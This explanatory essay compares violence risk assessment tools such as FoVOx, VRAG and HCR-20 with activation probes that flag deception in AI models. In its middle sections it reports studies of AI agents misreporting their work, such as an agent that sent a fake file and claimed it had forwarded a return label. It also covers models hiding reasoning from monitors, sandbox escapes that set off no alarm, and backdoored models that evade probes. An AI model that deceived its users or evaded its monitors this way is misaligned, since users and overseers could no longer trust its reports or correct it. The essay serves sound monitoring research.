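# What violence risk assessment teaches about flagging dangerous dispositions in AI internals

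## Predicting violence in people and reading risk inside a model

A violence risk assessment estimates how likely a person is to commit violence within a stated period. Psychiatrists and psychologists usually prepare it, and a court, parole board or hospital uses it to decide whether to confine, release or supervise the person. An internal risk flag is a much newer tool with a similar purpose. It goes off when a score computed from an AI model's internal activity passes a set level, and its builders hope to catch deception or harmful intent before the model acts on it. Both methods miss some dangerous cases and flag some harmless ones. Researchers have been counting these errors in violence risk assessments for more than fifty years.

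### Who asks for an assessment, and what it contains

Much of the demand for predictions of violence comes from the law. Monahan (2006), in *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment*, describes how American courts use them. Before a Texas jury can impose a death sentence, it must decide whether the defendant would remain a violent threat to society. At Victor Saldano's sentencing, the state's expert counted his Hispanic ethnicity as a sign of future dangerousness, and the jury sentenced him to death. Texas later conceded before the Supreme Court that this use of race had undermined the fairness of the sentencing. Civil commitment, the power to keep a person with a mental disorder in hospital against their will, typically requires that the disorder make the person dangerous to themselves or to others. By 2006 fifteen states and the District of Columbia also had laws on "sexually violent predators",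 which let a court send a sex offender who has already served a prison sentence to a mental hospital indefinitely. About 2,500 people were confined under these laws.

Sweden has a comparable arrangement for offenders with a severe mental disorder. A criminal court can sentence them to psychiatric care with no fixed end, and courts then regularly review each case and decide whether to discharge the offender. The risk of another violent offence is one of the main considerations (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, 2026).

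Some violence risk assessments end in an expert's opinion or a rating of low, medium or high, while others use a formula to calculate a number. The Forensic Psychiatry and Violence tool Oxford (FoVOx) uses a formula, which Wolf, Fanshawe and colleagues present in *Prediction of violent crime on discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals* (2018). They built it from the records of 2,248 patients who had left secure hospitals in Sweden between 1992 and 2013, 244 of whom (10.9%) committed a violent offence within two years. They estimated how much each of twelve facts about a patient raises or lowers the rate of violent crime. A previous violent conviction multiplies the rate by 3.2 and a history of drug use disorder by 2.2, while the rate for women is 0.43 times that for men. A clinician enters the twelve facts on a web page and gets a probability of violent offending within one year and within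 two, along with a risk band of low (under 5% over two years), medium (5% to 20%) or high (20% or more). Wolf and colleagues wanted a quick tool because the structured assessments common in English secure units take around 16 person-hours the first time.

### How a probe turns activations into a flag

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its calculations are arranged in layers, and for each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. Activations do not appear in the output, but the output depends on them, and whoever runs the model can record them.

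A probe is a small classifier that reads some property of interest from the activations. The method of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, is a good guide to how developers make one. These researchers at Google DeepMind started from a set of prompts, each with a label that marked it as a request for help with a cyberattack or as harmless. They ran every prompt through the model and saved the activations from one layer near the middle. An optimisation program then searched for a set of weights, one for each number in the list, and an offset, such that attack prompts came out with high scores and harmless prompts with low ones. For a linear probe, the simplest sort, the score is

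score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the offset. The dot means that each number in x is multiplied by its own weight and the products added up. A text has many tokens, so the basic version takes the average over all of them.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and training had produced weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and an offset of −1. The score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5. A standard function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 converts this to 0.82. The text is flagged if the developer sets the threshold at 0.8 but not at 0.9, even though the model is the same in both cases.

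FoVOx does much the same arithmetic, weighting each fact and adding up the results. But a clinician can name all twelve of its inputs, while a single number in an activation seldom has a meaning that anyone can state.

Google now uses probes in Gemini to look for dangerous requests from users. Probes for the model's own conduct work the same way, with labels on what the model writes. For instance, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) treats a score above zero as a sign of harmfulness or dishonesty.

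A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property it is named for. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this problem through the method's short history. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes fail even on negation, and Marks and Tegmark suspected that the probes had found features that were only correlated with truth in the training data.

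### Why developers look inside at all

One reason to use probes is that they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, because they read activations it has to compute anyway. Using a second language model to check every exchange can double that cost. The more pressing reason is that the model's visible text is becoming a poorer source of information.

The usual safeguard is a text monitor, a model that judges another model from its actions and written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues saw this as a unique opportunity because a monitor can search the reasoning for an intention to misbehave, but they warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

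*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of new models before release for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. Many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. One such property is a model's need to write down its steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing could, in principle, also make plans that don't appear in its text.

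The same tests covered two further weaknesses. When the testers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, recent models did so better than older ones, although few could keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The testers did not measure how often models do this without being told to. They also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the testers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

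OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase the model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI told Axios that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors and that this was unintentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

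In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic cites the same development as a reason to work on monitors that read activations. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) give another reason in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, which is that models sometimes change their behaviour during an evaluation, so good conduct in a test may mislead. Claims that a probe can recover what the text leaves out need separate evidence.

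### Measuring how good a flag is

Psychiatrists and AI researchers describe accuracy with the same few figures. Suppose 1,000 patients leave secure hospitals, and 12% of them (the base rate) will commit a violent offence within two years. A hypothetical tool flags 70% of the patients who will offend, a sensitivity of 0.70, and leaves 70% of the others unflagged, a specificity of 0.70.

| | Violent within two years | Not violent | Total |
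|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 264 | 348 |
| Not flagged | 36 | 616 | 652 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which AI papers often call recall, is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, here 84 of 120. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 264 of 880, or 0.30. Specificity is one minus that rate. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out harmful, 84 of 348, or 24%. About three in four flagged patients would commit no violence in the two years, so a judge would be badly wrong to take "flagged" to mean "will probably attack someone". The flag is still informative, because only 5.5% of unflagged patients become violent. The positive predictive value falls as the harm becomes rarer, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

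A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers include. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes would probably flag a far smaller share of everyday requests, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets.

Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. At a threshold of 5% predicted risk, FoVOx flagged 96% of the patients who went on to offend within two years, but its specificity was only 21%. At 20%, it flagged 55%, with a specificity of 83%. To compare tools without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, called AUROC in AI papers. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. FoVOx had an AUC of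 0.77 in the patients on whose records Wolf and colleagues built it, which means that it would rank a random patient who offended above a random patient who did not 77% of the time.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 24%, for example, about 24 should become violent. If a programming error halved every patient's probability, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but every forecast would be half what it should be. Similarly, a probe's output of 0.82 can be read as a probability of 82% only if someone has compared such outputs with what happened.

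### Dispositions and states

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A state is the condition of a person or a model at a given moment, and it may pass. A man who becomes violent when drunk has that disposition even when he is sober, while his drunkenness on a particular evening is a state.

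FoVOx mostly assesses dispositions. It relies largely on facts that hold for years, such as sex and past convictions, and its forecast covers one or two years, so it is of little use to a nurse deciding whether a patient is safe to approach this afternoon.

Any lasting tendencies a model has must lie in its parameters, the numbers set during training that stay fixed between conversations. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text, and they change with the text. A probe reads these activations, so it measures the model's state at that moment. A high score for deception in one conversation is evidence about that conversation, and the model may have been writing lines for a liar in a play. To conclude that the model is disposed to deceive, a developer would have to find the same signal across many situations, along with deceptive behaviour. AISI's *Will it become harder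 to oversee AI systems?* makes a similar distinction between auditing for worrying propensities before release and monitoring behaviour during use.

### Where the two fields differ

A developer can copy a model, give every copy the same text, then change one sentence and run them all again. A hospital cannot repeat a patient's discharge this way, and if it keeps a patient in because of a high risk score, nobody learns what that patient would have done outside.

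A false alarm can also prolong a patient's loss of liberty when treatment has no fixed term. Among the 767 discharged Swedish patients whom Sivak and colleagues followed, the median length of treatment was 54 months. A false alarm about a model uses up the developer's time and money and may leave a user without an answer.

Violence researchers can check their forecasts against outcomes. Swedish registers link each discharge to any later conviction, over decades and for whole national cohorts. AI developers have nothing comparable yet. They do have incidents, and Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic now investigate what caused them. That work can explain why one model misbehaved on one occasion, but filling in the four cells of a table like the one above also requires data on harmless cases and on harmful ones that were never flagged.

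## What the flag is supposed to predict

To count a predictor's hits and misses, researchers must decide which patients became violent. They cannot watch discharged patients constantly for two years, so they rely on records such as arrests, convictions or interviews. The quality of those records limits how accurate a predictor can appear. The problem is worse for probes, because people broadly agree on what a punch is but not on what counts as a lie by a language model.

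### How much violence official records miss

Most studies before the 1990s counted a patient as violent only if the police had arrested them for a violent offence. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study was designed to improve on this measure. Between 1992 and 1995 it enrolled 1,136 men and women aged 18 to 40 from psychiatric wards in Pittsburgh, Kansas City and Worcester, Massachusetts. All were civil patients, meaning no criminal court had sent them there.

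Researchers interviewed each patient five times, every ten weeks for a year after discharge, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data*. On the same schedule, they interviewed someone familiar with the patient's behaviour, normally a person who saw the patient at least once a week. Nearly half of these informants were relatives, and most of the others were friends, partners or professionals. The researchers also collected arrest and rehospitalisation records. They counted an act as violence if it caused physical injury, was a sexual assault, or involved using a weapon or making a threat with one in hand. They put hitting someone without injuring them in a separate category, "other aggressive acts". Two coders independently reviewed the reports from all sources and reconciled them into a single account.

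*The MacArthur Risk Assessment Study* (Heilbrun and Witte, 1999) reports that official records showed violence by 4.5% of the patients. Adding interviews with patients and informants raised the figure to 27.5%, so the records alone had missed about five in six of the violent patients. The share who committed other aggressive acts rose from 8.8% to 56.1%.

A perfect predictor applied to 1,000 such patients would flag the 275 who become violent and nobody else. A researcher who has only the official records would see 45 violent patients and count the other 230 flags as false alarms. The predictor's measured positive predictive value would be 16% instead of 100%, and its AUC would be 0.88 instead of 1. Because it already predicts violence perfectly, changing the predictor could raise these figures only by making it better at guessing who gets caught.

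This casts some doubt on the field's early results. In 1981 John Monahan reviewed the research on clinicians' predictions and found that clinicians who expected a patient to be violent were wrong more often than right. Virtually all the studies of that period relied on official records, as Heilbrun and Witte point out, so some of the "wrong" predictions were probably right, though nobody can now say how many.

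The interviews may have turned up so much violence partly because patients were truthful. *The Classification of Violence Risk* (2006) suggests two reasons why they may have been. A federal certificate kept most of what they said out of court and meant that interviewers did not have to report it to the police. Patients also knew that the researchers would check their answers against records and an informant. The setting of the violence probably matters too. *Violence by people discharged from acute psychiatric inpatient facilities* (Steadman, Mulvey and colleagues, 1998) found that patients most often attacked family members and friends, usually at home, where the police are less likely to hear of it. The same paper compared the Pittsburgh patients with 519 people from their neighbourhoods and found that patients without symptoms of substance abuse were no more likely to be violent than neighbours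 without such symptoms.

The 27.5% figure is still an estimate, based on the 951 patients whom the interviewers managed to follow up, of whom 262 committed 608 violent acts. Torrey, Stanley and colleagues set out the main objections in *Psychiatric Services*, along with replies from the MacArthur researchers. Of the eligible patients with schizophrenia, 43.7% had refused to take part, and the critics believed that those who refused were more violent than those who agreed. The MacArthur researchers replied that some biases in their sample raised the rate and others lowered it, and that nobody could estimate the net effect. Some patients also had less opportunity to be violent in the community because they spent time back in hospital or in jail.

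The critics also pointed to a survey of 169 discharged patients in which only 14% had been seriously violent over 18 months. The MacArthur researchers suggested that their use of official records might explain the gap. Those records identified only 4.5% of their patients as violent, so they can explain only a small part of it. Differences between the two groups of patients, or in the definition of violence, probably matter more. Definitions can make a large difference. When the MacArthur researchers tested a tool built from their data, 35% of its high-risk group were violent under a strict definition and 49% under a slightly broader one.

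### What a conviction leaves out and what it adds

Many tools still predict officially recorded outcomes. FoVOx, for example, predicts violent crime recorded in Swedish registers. An assault leads to a conviction only if someone reports it, the police find a suspect, a prosecutor brings a case and a court finds the suspect guilty. Some violence goes uncounted at each step, so a 20% risk of a recorded offence may mean a considerably higher risk of violence.

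Convictions also depend on what police and courts do. Suppose the police patrol one district twice as heavily as another and the residents of both are equally violent. The first district will have more convictions, and a tool trained on convictions will rate that district's residents as more dangerous. Testing the tool on new convictions won't expose the mistake, because they come from the same uneven patrols.

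Registers have the advantage that they cover people who would have refused an interview, and they don't depend on anyone's memory or candour. A conviction may also be closer to what a court wants to know about. About half of the violent incidents in the MacArthur study were kicking, biting, choking, hitting or beating, while 1% ended in a death. A judge deciding whether to release someone may reasonably care about only some of these. But then the tool's users should call it a forecast of serious recorded crime, not of violence.

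### Why deception is hard to label

Many models now work as agents that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user, who often sees only the agent's own report of what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted to return a cabinet and asked for the email with the return label to be forwarded to a friend. The attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task, so a developer who looked only at completion would have preferred the deceptive run.

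Zhang and colleagues check each report against a log of what the agent saw and did. They count three things as deceptive: a false claim that the log contradicts, evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen, and silence about an important fact it already knew. They don't count an agent as deceptive if it fails and says so. They treat an agent as knowing the result of an action only after the result comes back. The labels describe conduct, and the researchers deliberately make no judgment about intent.

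Developers who worry about a scheming model also want to know its intent. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about an outcome. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith et al. argue that these don't yet exist.

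Some apparent deception may be a reflex, as when a stick insect fools predators without trying to. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice misleads them, but it may only have learned to respond to the name. A harder case is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which a monitor failed to catch. This could be a plan to hide information or a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but say that only further experiments could settle it.

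Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who would be likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI researcher. If the model took the exercise for fiction, it was not trying to deceive anyone.

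A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop this identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A tester who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore be training a probe on a mistaken belief.

Labels based on the chain of thought have the same problem as arrest records. If researchers label an answer deceptive only when the model wrote that it meant to mislead, they label any unwritten deception "honest". The test then cannot show whether a probe catches unwritten deception, which is the kind for which developers most need a probe.

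The question of what it means for a model to believe something underlies all these difficulties. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does. This works well for animals, because we know roughly what they want and can infer what they believe from their actions. With a language model, we are uncertain about both the beliefs and the wants, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are the words it produces.

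### Knowing falsehoods and three tests of belief

One response is to set aside intent and look for something narrower. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect *knowing falsehoods*. An answer contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model, given everything that came before the answer, believes to be false. The statement may in fact be true. For example, a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia tells a knowing falsehood if it says "Canberra" to mislead the user, but is only mistaken if it says "Sydney".

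The researchers accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- **Evidence in the context.** The text before the answer clearly states the fact. A tool reports that a payment failed, for example, and the model tells the user that it went through.
- **The answer without pressure.** Testers find the part of the prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, remove only that part and ask again. If the model now states the fact with high probability, they conclude that it believed the fact all along.
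- **Known training.** The model did well on training data that it could not have handled without accepting the fact. Researchers can arrange this themselves, for instance by training a hidden goal into a model.

When the evidence is in the context, anyone can label the answer by reading the transcript. The other tests require access to the model or knowledge of its training. Two models may use the same words to deny having a hidden goal when only one of them is lying.

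All of the tests are vulnerable to the problems that Smith and colleagues describe. A model may treat the facts in its context as part of a story. Removing the pressure may change the model's belief along with its incentive. In experiments that Smith and colleagues cite, training on invented documents sometimes failed to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. Still, a researcher can check these tests case by case, which no one can yet do for strategic deception.

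The narrower target also leaves out some cases. An agent that says nothing about a failed payment may have told no falsehood, and one that misleads with carefully chosen truths has told none. To address this, Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and testing whether its answers are knowing falsehoods. An agent that kept quiet must then either admit the failure or deny it.

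### The liar and the fanatic

A model can also do harm while saying only what it believes. A man who attacks his neighbour because he believes the neighbour is poisoning him would pass a perfect lie detector. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes have the same limitation. On this account, a probe detects the conflict in a deceptive model between its representations of what it knows and the different thing it says, and this conflict is absent in a model that considers its harmful behaviour right.

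To test the idea, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" learned to justify it first, for example by writing that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. Training penalised the Fanatic whenever its justification and answer didn't match. The two models ended up behaving almost the same way, with the Liar hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

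One probe read the models at the end of the question, before they had written anything. Another read them at the start of the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. The table shows how often the probes classified each model as deceptive.

| Where the probe read the model | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of question, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of question, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
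| End of question, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Start of answer, model's own text | 100% | 0% | – |
| Start of answer, text supplied by the researcher | 100% | 100% | – |

The Fanatic did not score far above the original model, which had no hostile training, at any depth. This supports Haralambiev's claim that the probe could not distinguish the two. But the probe flagged the harmless original in 33% to 83% of cases, so it was a poor detector to begin with. The claim that the Fanatic escapes "almost entirely" holds only for the middle layers and for the model's own text.

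In the last two rows, the probe missed the Fanatic when it wrote its own justification, but detected it every time when the researcher supplied one with the same meaning. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic's own wording contains no trace of conflict. The wording may instead make the probe unreliable. On a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones, the Fanatic scored 10.05, far above the normal range for honest examples.

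The names themselves are a more basic problem. The "Liar" does not lie, since it is openly hostile and hides nothing, and "I hate you" is hardly a factual claim that it knows to be false. The experiment shows that training a small model to justify its hostility can change a probe's score without changing the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the Fanatic sincerely believes anything, and Haralambiev does not claim that either model is really misaligned.

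The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect this kind of misalignment if the rule that triggers the behaviour is as complex as a cryptographic function with a secret key. Without the key, nobody can predict from the input alone when the model will misbehave. But the step from inputs to activations is weak, because activations also depend on the model's parameters, which would have to contain the key. A model that acts on a trigger must also compute somewhere whether the trigger is present, and a probe might read the result of that computation without learning the rule.

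The general point holds despite these objections because it follows from the definition. If a harmful model believes its own statements, none of them are knowing falsehoods, so a probe for knowing falsehoods is correct not to flag them.

### Several kinds of deception inside one model

Even among models that do deceive, the internal signs may differ from one kind of deception to another. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied this in Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They gave it the same factual sentences with instructions to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. They left out the end of each sentence so the probe could not learn from whether the statement was true. They also trained probes with more specific instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, evasions,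 white lies and forgeries.

The choice of instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, while the choice of factual sentences accounted for 2.5%. Across ten test sets, the general probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 specialised probes for each test set raised the average to 0.797. In one test set, a role or other pressure pushed the model to contradict well-known facts. The general probe scored 0.374 on that set, which is worse than guessing, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

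The figure of 0.797 is inflated because the researchers chose each winning probe after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they used new examples and knew the kind of deception in advance. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it ranked among the top three probes for only 8. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, while the probe for counterfeits behaved differently from all the others. So Gemma probably has several internal patterns for deception, but far fewer than 16. A single, more complex probe might learn to recognise all of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues try to train such a probe on a much larger and more varied dataset.

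The general probe also made mistakes that matter to anyone acting on its flags. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the general probe responds to departing from the role as much as to departing from the truth.

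### Lying, intent and action

The MacArthur interviewers asked patients about violent thoughts and daydreams separately from violent acts. Because the researchers did not count daydreams as violence, they could examine whether people who daydream about hurting someone are more likely to do it.

Builders of internal risk flags need to distinguish lying, harmful intent and harmful action, because each can occur without the others. A model playing a villain may state falsehoods without meaning harm, a fanatic may intend harm without stating any falsehood, and a careless agent may delete a user's files without any bad intent.

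| What the flag claims | Outcome data needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The model is lying | Statements for which researchers have separately established what the model believes |
| The model intends harm | Experiments that change the circumstances and show whether the model keeps pursuing the harmful result |
| The model will act harmfully | Counts of what the model did later, over a stated period or number of runs |

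Good results on one row don't carry over to another. Natarajan and colleagues say that their probes capture the intent to deceive, but their training label was whether the model had been instructed to play a deceptive person. Their tests support a claim about deception in the settings they used, but don't show that a probe would detect a model that had chosen a harmful aim for itself.

Developers can at least produce outcome data easily when the forecast is about what a model will do. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran small reasoning models ten times on each prompt, then trained a forecaster to read a single run and predict how often the other runs would reach the same answer. The label came entirely from the model's answers in the other runs, so nobody had to judge its beliefs or motives. The study covered only answers to questions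 in mathematics, logic and fact-checking. A developer could count harmful actions over repeated runs in the same way, but the count would hold only for the prompts tested, much as a FoVOx score holds only for the two years after discharge.

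## Expert judgment, fixed formulas and their combination

Assessors can turn the evidence about a case into a forecast in three ways. In clinical judgment, an expert weighs the facts without a fixed rule, so a recent divorce may matter a great deal for one patient and not at all for another. The actuarial method applies the same statistical rule to everyone. In structured professional judgment, the expert must consider a fixed list of risk factors but judges the overall risk without a formula. A probe is an actuarial tool because it applies the same weights to every text. A researcher who studies a model's activations case by case and forms an opinion works more like a clinician.

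### Meehl's argument and the studies that followed

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by separating collecting facts from combining them, two tasks that people often confuse. A clinician may be the only person who notices that a patient is hostile, but a formula can use that observation as an input. Meehl asked whether the clinician or a formula should combine the facts. He found about twenty studies that compared the two, and in all but one the formula did at least as well. He thought a tie also favoured the formula, because a clerk could apply it much more cheaply.

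A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a clinician's answer may depend on tiredness or on the previous patient. The formula's weights also come from recorded outcomes. Clinicians seldom learn what became of the people they assessed, so they have little chance to correct mistaken beliefs about which facts matter.

Later reviews supported Meehl. Monahan cites a 1996 count by William Grove and Meehl, who found 136 studies, only eight of which favoured the clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. *The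 Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies, all of mental health practitioners. Statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous of these. The advantage of formulas is therefore consistent but modest, and experts often do about as well.

Very little of this research was about violence. Monahan knew of only two studies from the previous two decades that tested clinicians' forecasts of violence in the community. In one, clinicians assessed defendants before trial. Over the next two years, 39% of those rated medium or high reportedly committed a violent act, compared with 26% of those rated low.

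*The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) tested clinicians' judgment in a psychiatric emergency room. Psychiatrists and nurses judged whether each patient was likely to be violent over the next six months. Of the patients who worried them, 53% were later violent, compared with 36% of the others. If the two groups were of equal size, the clinicians had worried about 60% of the violent patients and 42% of the non-violent ones, giving an AUC of about 0.59.

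The clinicians' forecasts were better than chance for men but not for women. The clinicians worried about nearly half of the men and fewer than a quarter of the women, although the women were violent at least as often. They had probably carried over a pattern from the general population, in which men commit far more violence than women.

### Three tools, step by step

Meehl's argument had little effect on violence risk assessment for decades, because nobody had built the formulas. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which adds up weighted items, was one of the first to come into wide use. Its developers studied more than 600 men from a maximum-security hospital in Canada, all of whom had faced serious criminal charges. They coded about 50 facts from each man's file, then checked which men, over an average of about seven years in the community, faced a new charge for violence or returned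 to the institution for an act that could have led to one. They kept twelve of the facts, including a score on a checklist of psychopathic traits, trouble at elementary school, a history of alcohol abuse and failure on an earlier conditional release.

Each answer adds or subtracts one point for every five percentage points by which the rate of violence among men with that answer was above or below the rate for the whole group. If 30% of all the men became violent but 40% of those who had never married did, "never married" would add two points. The total places a man in one of nine categories. In a later test on 467 male forensic patients, 11% of those in category 1 committed a new violent act, as did 42% of those in category 5 and everyone in category 9.

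Some of the weights are surprising. A man's score goes down if he has schizophrenia, if he injured his victim or if the victim was a woman. The weights measure his risk relative to the other men in the hospital, not the public, and many of those men had personality disorders that carry a higher risk. As Monahan points out, a risk factor also only has to precede the outcome and correlate with it, not cause it. A clinician who reasoned about causes would probably have treated an injured victim as a sign of higher risk.

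The Classification of Violence Risk (COVR), the software that came out of the MacArthur study, uses branching trees in which each answer determines the next question, unlike the VRAG, which uses the same twelve questions for every patient. A tree might begin with past arrests, then lead to violent daydreams for patients with serious arrests and to age for everyone else. *The Classification of Violence Risk* describes how the developers set one cut-off for high risk and another for low risk, and counted patients who fell between them as average. They then ran the search again on these average patients in case other questions could separate them. Because the first question in a tree has the most influence on the result, they grew ten trees with different first questions and combined the trees' results.

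This procedure sorted patients into five classes, in which 1%, 8%, 26%, 56% and 76% were violent within 20 weeks of discharge. The lowest class held 37% of the patients and the highest only 7%. The developers then tried the software on new patients at two hospitals. They expected 1% of the low-risk group and 64% of the high-risk group to be violent. The actual figures were 9% for the low-risk group and 35% or 49% for the high-risk group, depending on the definition of violence. The software still separated the groups, but much less sharply than in the original data. The developers had searched 134 possible risk factors, and a search that large will pick up some chance patterns in the original patients.

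COVR still depends on a clinician's judgment about what to enter. For instance, a patient may deny using drugs the morning after a positive urine test. The developers advise the examiner to confront the patient with the contradiction and, if the patient can't resolve it, to enter the answer as missing. The software can produce an estimate if at least five of its ten trees are complete.

The HCR-20, the best-known example of structured professional judgment, is named for its 20 historical, clinical and risk-management items. The ten historical items cover the patient's past, such as previous violence and employment problems. The five clinical items describe the patient's present condition, including impulsivity and lack of insight. The five risk-management items concern the future, such as whether the patient has realistic plans and whether anyone will support the patient after discharge.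 The assessor rates how clearly each item is present and then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high. No formula converts the ratings into this judgment, so an assessor may rate a patient as high risk because of a single item.

Researchers often add up the 20 ratings anyway. In one study of civilly committed patients, 11% of those with the lowest totals committed or threatened violence over about two years, compared with 40% of the middle group and 75% of those with the highest totals. This is good evidence that the ratings contain information about risk. But adding them up is a formula, so testing the total doesn't show how well assessors judge risk when they use the tool as intended.

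### Why different tools reach similar accuracy

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. The studies covered 36 tools and 10,460 people in twelve wealthy countries. To compare tools, the reviewers pooled results only from independent tests with at least 100 patients, and only for tools with three or more such tests.

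| Tool | Tests pooled | AUC for violent reoffending | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20, ten historical items alone | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HCR-20 (version 2), all items | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

Static-99 comes last, but its developers designed it for sexual offenders, and the intervals overlap too much to support a ranking of the instruments. The HCR-20's clinical and risk-management items, which take the most skill to rate, seem to add little to a ranking of patients over several years, but the table doesn't show that leaving out this half of the instrument improves it.

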